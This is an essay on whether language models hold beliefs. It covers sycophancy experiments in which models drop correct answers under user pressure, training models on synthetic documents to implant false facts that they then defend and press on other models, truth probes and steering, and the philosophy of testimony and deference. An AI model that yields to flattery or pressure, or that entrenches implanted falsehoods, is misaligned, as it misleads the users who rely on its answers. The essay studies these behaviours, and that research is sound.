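Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers under pressure and corrected wrong ones when given evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note containing evidence. Three of the models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their right answers and corrected 60% to 64% of their wrong ones. The fourth, Qwen3-8B,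 came closest to how a believer should behave, abandoning 17% and correcting 54%.

The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure, and this often made them resist evidence too. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate at which evidence corrected its mistakes by about 50 percentage points.

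Frontier models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a suggested answer that contradicted their own, and made the suggestion correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted only 27%, against 98% for Sonnet 5. On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would seem to have firmer beliefs, when it may just be harder to correct.

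Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy on factual questions comes mostly from giving the user's word too much weight, and less from seeking approval. The models they tested followed experts and lookup tools more readily than users, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's mistake swayed them about as much as when the user would see it.

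This result doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing, even though a flatterer might be expected to stop once the person had left the room. A habit can outlast its purpose, much as people nod while talking on the telephone.

Tran tested a user's disagreement separately from the answer the user supplies. Asking a small Qwen model again and again corrected only two of the 81 wrong answers it had already repeated once, while stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer also made models abandon many right ones. Tran measured confidence in four ways at the same points in the conversation, and the results conflicted. So a chatbot sounding less sure after an objection doesn't by itself show that its degree of belief has fallen.

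### False facts that survive a challenge

Researchers can also give a model a new belief, or something like one, and test how well it lasts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, including articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and ordinary web text. One such claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

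The trained model used the false temperature in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also used the false temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The researchers then told the model that its recent training had included something false and to answer from first principles. In another test, a second language model pointed out contradictions over four turns. The trained model kept most of the implanted claims in both tests, and it often tried to persuade the second model that they were true.

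When the researchers merely gave the model a false claim in its instructions, it used the claim in similar tasks but often dropped it under challenge. Plausibility mattered as well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. (The researchers also compared the model's internal states for implanted and genuine facts, which is a matter for probes.)

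One model defended a wrong baking temperature, while others abandoned 2 + 2 = 4, but the tests used different models and different kinds of pressure. Slocum and colleagues' opponent argued about the facts and didn't appeal to the model's friendship with the user. Sokol and colleagues asked for trust and questioned whether a model can know anything.

The model's firmness isn't entirely to its credit, either. A baker who hears good arguments against her oven setting should reconsider it. An implanted claim that survives good arguments is well entrenched, but someone who responds well to evidence would have given it up.

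### People give way too

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after hearing a group of actors answer. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the error rate rose with the size of the group, from 2.8% against one actor to 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. Few people would conclude from these errors that the participants had no beliefs about the lines.

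*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that six frontier models also conformed to answers attributed to others. On average, they conformed more as the number of others rose to five, with little change between five and ten. The paper cautions that social pressure, which explains Asch's result, has no meaningful equivalent for a language model.

People also contradict themselves without pressure from an experimenter. A man may agree with his father about taxes at lunch, agree with friends who hold the opposite view that evening, and think he has one view.

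Some of the difference between people and models may therefore be a matter of degree. Sokol and colleagues expect people to protect core beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, but didn't test any people with their script.

People and chatbots differ more clearly after they give in. Someone who gives in to a friend may feel embarrassed and be better prepared the next time. A new instance of the chatbot starts again with the original answer, so a determined user can try the same trick until it works.

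### No belief, a weak belief or an overridden one

If a model changes its answer merely because someone insists, that is more direct evidence that it lacks conviction than that it lacks belief. Whether it had a belief to drop is a separate question with at least three possible answers.

A model that changes its answer under pressure may have had no belief, and only continued the conversation in a plausible way. This is hardest to accept when the model had applied the claim elsewhere, as Slocum and colleagues' models did. The model may instead have had a weak belief. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) supports this explanation by citing evidence that models conform more when they are unsure of their first answer. Or a trained habit of agreeing may have overridden a belief that was still there. The correct facts left in models' reasoning support this, although written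 reasoning may not fully record what produced the answer. The right explanation may well differ between conversations.

An experiment could separate them by checking what else changes when the answer changes. Researchers would first use the chatbot's choices to estimate its degree of belief about many receipts, as Smolin and Wilder did for patients. They would then randomly assign each conversation a letter from the hotel, a single "it's fine", or ten repetitions of "it's fine". Afterwards, they would ask the chatbot to total the genuine claims for a finance department that will check the figure against the hotel's records.

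If the chatbot had no belief, its choices about a receipt would have been inconsistent even before the pressure. If it had a weak belief, the total would change along with its answer, mostly for receipts it had been unsure about. If it had set its belief aside to be agreeable, it would tell the office worker that the 3 March receipt was fine but still leave that receipt out of the total.

The result would be hardest to interpret if the chatbot changed its total after ten repetitions, even for a receipt it had been almost sure about. It might have changed its mind for a bad reason, or its habit of agreeing might have extended to the total. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the network's internal representation of the claim changes just as the chatbot changes its answer.

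## Looking for beliefs inside the network

If the chatbot withdraws its accusation after the tenth "it's fine", the office worker can judge only from what it writes. Researchers with access to the network can also read the numbers it computed while producing that reply, and check whether anything in them still indicates that the receipt is false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that access to a model's internals makes up for not being able to test its beliefs with bets. An economist can find out which of two events a man thinks is more likely by offering him a dollar if one of them happens and letting him choose which. Nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money if they could. But researchers can read and edit its internal activity, and restart it from the same state as often as they like, which no psychologist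 can do with a person.

### How to train a probe

The probes for Othello-GPT recovered the colours of squares from the network's activity. A truth probe tries to recover a model's verdict on a statement in the same way, rather as one might try to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and label them 1 or 0.
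2. Feed each statement to the language model and record h, the list of numbers that one layer holds for the last word. Information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the network can't register whether the whole statement is true until it reaches the end.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring p = σ(w·h + b) as close as possible to the labels. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
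4. Fix w and b, and test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The language model stays the same throughout. In a real network, h contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it has only two, and that they are (2, 1) for "The Earth orbits the Sun". If training has produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible values of h, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

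This kind of probe returns a number for any input, including a claim about a town that doesn't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore introduces a probe that can also classify a statement as neither true nor false.

### Probes that stumbled over "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on OPT 6.7b, a language model from Facebook. Their probes were small neural networks rather than the one-line formula above. They used 6,084 statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", covering six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements about animals look like. The probes did fairly well on the unseen subjects.

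In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similarly good results. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
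|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negations added to the training data | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Five of the six scores in the middle row are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would give each one the same label as the original, and about 82% of the original labels were correct. The probes scored higher than that, so they were somewhat sensitive to negation, but not nearly enough to label the negated facts reliably.

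Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in others. They left open whether the model had beliefs, which they regard as largely an empirical question.

Later research suggests why the probes failed. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that models have a general truth direction and also a polarity direction, which points the opposite way for negated statements. In an invented example, a true affirmative statement is at +1 on the general direction and +1.2 on the polarity direction, and a true negated statement is at +1 and −1.2. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't teach it to ignore polarity, so it might give the two directions weights of 1 and 1.2. It would then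 score the true affirmative statement 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 and the true negated one 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and so classify the negated statement as false.

With enough negated examples, a probe could learn to ignore polarity. Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 others when they retrained the probe for scientific facts, which may be why it improved so little.

### A probe trained without labels

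Labelling statements limits researchers to questions they can already answer. In 2022 Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid this by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave the model pairs such as "The 3 March receipt is false" (x⁺) and "The 3 March receipt is not false" (x⁻), and trained a probe to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe if its two numbers don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers. For the pair (0.9, 0.1), the loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. For (0.5, 0.5), it is (0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0.25. Without the second term, a probe could get a loss of zero by giving 0.5 for everything.

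But the pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01. A probe that got every verdict exactly backwards would score as well as one that got them all right, so researchers need some other information to tell which end of the scale means "true".

A probe can have an equally low loss if it detects something other than truth. Suppose most people believe that bats are blind, and a probe detects what most people believe. The probe gives "Bats are blind" 0.9 and "Bats are not blind" 0.1. A probe that detects truth gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both probes have a loss of 0.01, so the loss can't distinguish truth from popular belief. With the expense claims, the probe might detect what the office worker suspects. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other possible features, such as "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable". They also report that this method, like Azaria and Mitchell's, gave unreliable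 results when statements contained negations.

Labels don't remove the problem, because researchers have to choose statements whose truth is well settled, and most such statements are also widely believed and easy to look up.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded by proposing four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree. The standards suit accounts that identify beliefs with inner states, and a dispositionalist could reject some of them.

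Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. A state that marked "Paris is the capital of France" as true only half the time would fail. This standard exists because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks, and mostly false ones usually wouldn't. It has to be applied carefully when somebody has deliberately taught the model falsehoods, as Slocum and colleagues did with baking temperatures.

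Coherence requires a state to mark sentences that mean the same thing alike, and to mark a sentence and its negation oppositely. A state fails this requirement if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. The representation should also cover combinations of sentences. If a probe can read whether the model marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should be able to do the same for the two joined by "and".

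Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A representation that worked for comparing numbers but not for locating cities would fail this standard. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity standard is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody has worked out how to read.

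A representation could meet all these standards and still have no effect on the model's output. Another standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces that output. A representation would fail this standard if researchers reversed it and the model carried on exactly as before. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends holding up a newspaper, that suggests it was relying on the representation.

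Testing whether a network uses a belief is hard in general, because how a belief affects behavior depends on goals. An honest adviser and a con artist both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they say very different things.

### What happened when researchers applied the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, and on individual attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens.

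Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, the researchers steered the models, which means adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the network's activity while it runs:

h′ = h + α·w

In the two-number example, setting α = −1 changes h from (2, 1) to (0.5, 2), and the probe's output falls from 0.82 to about 0.15. That fall follows from the arithmetic alone, so the evidence has to come from what the model does next. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering reliably changed the models' behaviour.

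On uniformity, they found that probes trained on varied data produced truth directions that held across subjects. This is encouraging, but it shows only that such a direction exists. A model might also register truth in other ways within each subject. Coherence was weaker. They measured it with calibrated probes and by moving probes between datasets, and describe it as moderate across models. The results looked especially promising for individual attention heads.

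Moderate coherence needn't rule out belief, since people are incoherent too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured degrees of belief were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. Still, the newer probes are weakest on consistency across negations, which is concerning because inconsistency there exposed the flaws in the early probes.

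The steering result is also ambiguous, because a direction that changes whether a model answers "true" might represent truth or might only push the model towards saying "true". *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) links probe scores to the answers a model goes on to give, and argues that neither probes nor steering targets concepts.

The best way to separate these explanations is to look for effects on behaviour that doesn't involve labelling anything as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) examined when models retract their own wrong answers. Models retracted an answer only when an internal signal marked it as incorrect, and steering that signal changed whether they retracted. Steering towards "incorrect" also made them more likely to try to check the answer. This looks more like the effect of a belief, because a person who suspects she has made a mistake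 checks her work. However, the signal often did not match what the same model appeared to know when asked simple factual questions.

### Does a probe need behaviour to back it up?

Friedman and Duede argue that methods like these are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs. They say a representation could meet all four standards and still be what philosophers call an acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is telling the truth, building her case on it and avoiding contradicting it, even if she privately doubts it.

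Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance partly by what makes each change. Acceptance depends on the practical stakes, so a barrister who accepts her client's story in court might refuse to lend him money on the strength of it. Belief is supposed to follow the evidence and stay the same from one setting to another. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't reveal this difference, because the stakes don't vary across the list.

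Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the categories they start with. Probes for Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the pieces as black and white or as the model's and its opponent's. Similarly, the labels researchers use to mark statements as true might equally well mark them as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts".

They recommend studying behaviour first, across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and different amounts of earlier text available to the model. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. The scientists learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments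 had missed.

The best reply is that this calls for better experiments with probes. Behaviour is ambiguous too, since a chatbot that agrees the receipt is fine may only be going along with the user.

Researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence separately and take a probe reading each time. In half the conversations, a false receipt would mean a small correction to the accounts, and in the other half, the colleague would lose her job. In half of each group, the chatbot would also see a letter from the hotel confirming the stay. If the chatbot believes that the receipt is false, the reading should be lower when it sees the letter and barely change with the stakes. If it has only accepted this, the reading should also depend on the stakes. Its recommendation could reasonably depend on the stakes in both cases, so the recommendation alone wouldn't distinguish belief from acceptance.

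Friedman and Duede could welcome this experiment, because they accept that studying the inside of networks is worthwhile and deny only that it is the largest part of the answer. Smolin and Wilder also see behavioural tests as a way to specify what researchers should look for inside. Herrmann and Levinstein trust behavioural evidence less, partly because the models they had in mind in 2024 didn't make long-term plans. Researchers can now study much more behaviour in agents that spend hours on a task, which weakens that reason for starting with the network.

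### Using a probe in a conversation

Researchers would still have to show that a probe trained on plain statements works in a chat about receipts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested part of this by training probes on plain text and then using them to rank true and false statements in the format that chatbots use. The probes ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% for Qwen 3 8B.

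To test one of the rival features, the same study trained another probe to separate falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what people of that era believed. The paper cautions that the truth probe might still be detecting how likely or coherent a statement is. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, by Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, raises a different concern, that much of the earlier evidence comes from artificial statements that don't resemble the text models generate.

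Even with a very good probe, the office worker couldn't be sure whether her colleague's receipt is false. A reading of 0.9 for that claim would be evidence of how the network represents it, and the network might be wrong. The reading would be most useful if it differed from what the chatbot said. If the chatbot said "it's fine" while the reading was high, that would suggest it had only gone along with her. If the reading fell as soon as she insisted, that would suggest the pressure had changed its verdict. A low reading wouldn't prove that the chatbot had no belief, since the model might represent it somewhere else or in a form the probe can't detect.

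The moral half of the chatbot's answer is harder to investigate. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a truth direction established on settled facts would also reveal a model's views on unsettled questions, and researchers could apply one to "You should report her". To know whether the result meant anything, they would first have to test the probe on moral statements with agreed answers, such as "It is wrong to torture animals for fun". Success there wouldn't show that the probe also works for a dilemma about a colleague, where people disagree. Researchers could label the dilemmas by majority vote, but then the probe might detect only the model's knowledge of what most people would say.

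## Whether an adviser must believe what it says

Even if the chatbot has no belief about the 3 March receipt, the office worker might still be able to learn from the chatbot that the receipt is false. People learn the temperature from thermometers, which believe nothing. But a thermometer doesn't use words, so a closer comparison is a person who says something true without believing it.

### Learning from a speaker who doesn't believe

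Many philosophers have held that a listener can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case that Jennifer Lackey uses against this view. Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to nine-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though her faith keeps her from believing it. The children believe her and seem to come to know something she doesn't.

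Lackey concludes in *Learning from Words* that a good source's statements have to be reliable but its beliefs don't, according to Aaron Zimmerman's 2008 review of the book. If she is right, the chatbot's lack of belief wouldn't by itself stop the office worker from learning from it.

One objection is that somebody further back, such as the scientists behind the textbook, did know what Stella taught. The same is true when a chatbot names the capital of Equatorial Guinea, because people who knew the answer wrote its training text. But nobody who wrote that text knew anything about the 3 March receipt. In another of Lackey's cases, which is closer to the receipt example, an eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. Persia had no right to trust her eyes, so she didn't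 know about the badger, but Fred seems to learn about it from her. He can only because her eyes were working. Similarly, the office worker can learn about the receipt only if something in the chatbot makes its answers depend on whether receipts are genuine.

Zimmerman accepts that the children learn from Stella but doubts that speakers' beliefs matter as little as Lackey suggests. Liars and flatterers greatly outnumber people like Stella, so it usually makes sense to reject a statement when we learn that the speaker doesn't believe it. This reasoning is about people and may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot that says what it doesn't believe might resemble Stella or a flatterer, and the tests of models under pressure suggest that it sometimes resembles a flatterer. Its record of true and false answers would help to show which it resembles.

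Philosophers also disagree about whether a listener needs such a record. Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it, because human beings naturally tend to tell the truth. Followers of David Hume ask for positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader would have no reason to doubt the notebook, but would be irrational to believe it. A chatbot is less mysterious than the aliens because it learned from human writing, but Reid's point about human nature doesn't clearly apply to it, so its users have more need of evidence that it is reliable.

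A listener can also fail to gain knowledge from a true statement. In Lackey's example, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because Quinn would have believed it even with strong evidence that Kevin was joking. Someone who would accept any answer from a chatbot is in the same position, even when the answer is right.

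In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that this discussion leaves out the difference between believing a speaker and believing a statement. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that somebody was there, whether or not that person meant to leave it. But when a speaker tells someone that the shop is open, she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this assurance is itself a reason to believe her. If she is wrong, the listener can complain to her, and if someone else challenges him, he can refer the challenge to her.

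On Moran's account, the chatbot's "I believe two of these are false" is more like the fingerprint. It could be excellent evidence, but the chatbot hasn't given anyone its word. Its developer could offer a guarantee, as the maker of a kettle does, but the office worker would then be trusting the developer.

In Lackey's reply, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn eavesdrops. She knows your friend as well as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend has assured only you, but Evelyn's belief seems as well supported as yours. This is a strong objection to the idea that an assurance makes a belief better founded, though the assurance does entitle you, unlike Evelyn, to complain if the shop is shut. The office worker is in roughly Evelyn's position. She can learn from the chatbot if it is reliable, but she can't hold it responsible if it is wrong.

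### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even a reliable adviser is sometimes wrong, and the office worker has her own impression of the receipts. Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two rules for combining an adviser's output with the user's own impression. Both apply to what he calls an artificial epistemic authority, a system much better placed than its user to find the truth about some subject. Some philosophers think only something with beliefs can be an authority. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which counts against that definition. His opponents could say these systems are only very good instruments, but this wouldn't change how much weight an output deserves.

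The first rule, AI preemptionism, is that the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. The second, the total evidence view, is that the user adds the output to those reasons and weighs everything together.

The main argument for replacement is the track-record argument. If an adviser is right more often than you are, then mixing in your own opinion will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the office worker faces a series of yes-or-no questions on which both answers start out equally likely. Her intuition is right 70% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 such questions, she can expect this:

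| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her intuition right | 63 | 7 |
| Her intuition wrong | 27 | 3 |

She and the chatbot agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of those, so an answer they share is about 95% likely to be right. They disagree on 34, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. Bayes' theorem gives the same results. Her intuition multiplies the odds of an answer by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the chatbot's answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. When they agree, the odds are 7/3 × 9 = 21 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the chatbot's answer are 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 3.9 to 1.

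The track-record argument is right about which answer she should give. The chatbot's answer is more likely to be right in every kind of case she can identify, and if she overruled it whenever they disagreed, her score would fall from 90 to 70. But if she let the chatbot's answer replace her own reasons, she would be 90% confident every time, when she could have been 95% confident where they agree and 79% where they disagree. This matters if a false accusation is so harmful that she should accuse her colleague only when she is more than 90% confident. If she also weighed her own intuition, she would accuse her colleague when the chatbot's answer matched her suspicion and hold back when it didn't.

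Weighing more evidence can also change the answer. If three people who are each right 70% of the time all disagree with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and they judge independently, the odds in their favour are (7/3)³ to 9, so their answer is about 59% likely to be right.

These figures assume that the office worker and the chatbot judge independently. Suppose she mentions her suspicion first, and the chatbot echoes it on half the questions. On those 50 questions they always agree, and she is right on 35. On the other 50 they agree on 33 and are right on 31.5. Altogether they agree on 83 questions and are right on 66.5 of them, so when they agree they are now right only 80% of the time. She can avoid much of this loss by forming her own view and not sharing it until the chatbot has answered. That won't help if the same evidence, such as a convincing forged letterhead, fools them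 both.

Lange raises three objections to replacement. The first is that an authority may not have all the user's reasons. The office worker might know that the hotel changed hands in February, which would explain the odd letterhead. Lange worries that a system's good record will lead people to assume it already takes into account whatever they know.

His second objection is that replacement can keep people following a bad authority, because they have set aside the reasons that might have exposed it. He thinks AI makes this worse by shaping what people see and by showing no signs of failure, such as hesitation. That last point applies more to a program that only labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning. But such signs help only if they are accurate, and models' replies sometimes contradict the reasoning before them.

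The third objection is that users can be left with conclusions they cannot justify. A doctor who drops her own reading of a scan in favour of a system's unexplained verdict no longer has any medical grounds for her diagnosis. If another doctor questions it, she can only repeat what the system said.

Lange therefore prefers the total evidence view. In his version, users should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

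- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. Read strictly, this rule is closer to replacement than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the office worker would ignore her contrary hunch and treat a 79% case like a 95% one. One advantage of the rule is that people can follow it without knowing any percentages.

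Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. A general chatbot reading expense claims probably fails the first condition unless somebody has tested it on claims like these.

### When an intuition deserves weight

The office worker's 70% was an assumption. Few people know how often their intuitions are right, and the strength of a feeling is a poor guide to its accuracy. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they reached largely the same view.

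"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" adopts Herbert Simon's idea that skilled intuition is recognition. For example, some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

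Such skill can develop only where the surroundings are regular enough to provide reliable cues and people get enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters work in fairly regular surroundings, but people picking individual shares do not, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to check. He was right remarkably often because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

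Kahneman had experienced false confidence while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he understood the candidates and could predict their performance. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about each new candidate.

Expertise can also be uneven within one job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. The same may be true of the office worker's intuition that her colleague is careless but honest. She sees missing receipts every month, so she has had plenty of feedback about carelessness, but she has probably had very little about honesty. If she checks only the people she distrusts, she will never find out when someone she trusts is cheating.

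Replacing human intuition with a calculation often helps. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with the results of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. One reason is that formulas are more consistent than people. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a formula from each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and on new cases the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

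A chatbot doesn't necessarily share this advantage, because it may not give the same answer every time, as a formula does. Kahneman and Klein also want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, although they warn that supervisors tend to grow less vigilant once it is making the decisions.

Some writers think a language model is more like intuition than reasoning. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) compares it to what psychologists call System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thought. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark in his Nobel lecture that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. On this view, a model produces fluent answers by association without checking them, so slower human reasoning has to govern it.

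The comparison helps explain why a fluent answer may feel more trustworthy than it is. But Rosenbacke and colleagues support it mainly with analogy and an example from an early chatbot, and they offer no experiment. It is a better fit for a model that answers immediately than for one that works through a problem first. It also wouldn't settle whether to trust the model, because intuitive judgements can be very good, as the nurses' were.

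If a model does resemble intuition, people can assess it as Kahneman and Klein assess an expert, by asking whether there are reliable signs that a receipt is false and whether the model has learned them from feedback. Pretraining teaches a model how people write about fraud, and human ratings teach it which answers people like, but neither normally provides feedback on whether a particular suspicious receipt turned out to be genuine. If a developer trained a model on thousands of audited claims, there would be much more reason to prefer its judgement to the office worker's.

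### When everyone asks the same adviser

It can be sensible for each person to defer and still be bad for a group if everyone does. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The total is about 0.98. This is an example of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

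Now suppose that they all copy one adviser who is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong on the same occasions. Most of that drop occurs even if only 21 of the 101 people copy the adviser, in which case the majority is right about 93% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, those 21 people all vote the wrong way, so at least 51 of the other 80 have to be right to outvote them.

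The theorem also shows when a group should defer to the adviser. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and copying the adviser would be much better. Real people are less independent than the example assumes, since many read the same newspapers and talk to one another. A group can keep much of the benefit of both its members' judgements and the adviser's if people record their own before anyone consults the adviser and somebody later reads what they wrote.

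### Moral questions

So far the questions have had answers that somebody could check. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2012) says he isn't troubled by depending on Google Maps in New York. He then imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions just as readily. Many people would be uneasy using it, even if its answers were as dependable as the map's directions. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called this kind of deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

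Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the unease by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone who asks a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat, and simply accepts the answer, may come to know that it is wrong. To understand why, she must also grasp the reason, and Hills describes this grasp as a set of six abilities. She can follow someone else's explanation, explain the matter in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and identify the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do the last two in similar cases.

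Suppose the office worker accepts that she should report her colleague for knowingly claiming money she hadn't spent. Next month another colleague submits the same taxi receipt twice by mistake. If the office worker understood why she should report the first colleague, she could see that the reason doesn't apply to the second. If she had only accepted the chatbot's verdict, she might report him too, or have to ask again. Abilities like these usually take practice, so one person can't give them to another just by stating a conclusion.

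Hills also thinks understanding matters to whether an act deserves moral credit. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that someone who acts on good moral advice may have a good reason to do so, just as a patient has a good reason to take a medicine on her doctor's word. Hills answers that the doctor still has expertise the patient lacks, and that the moral adviser likewise has something the person following the advice doesn't.

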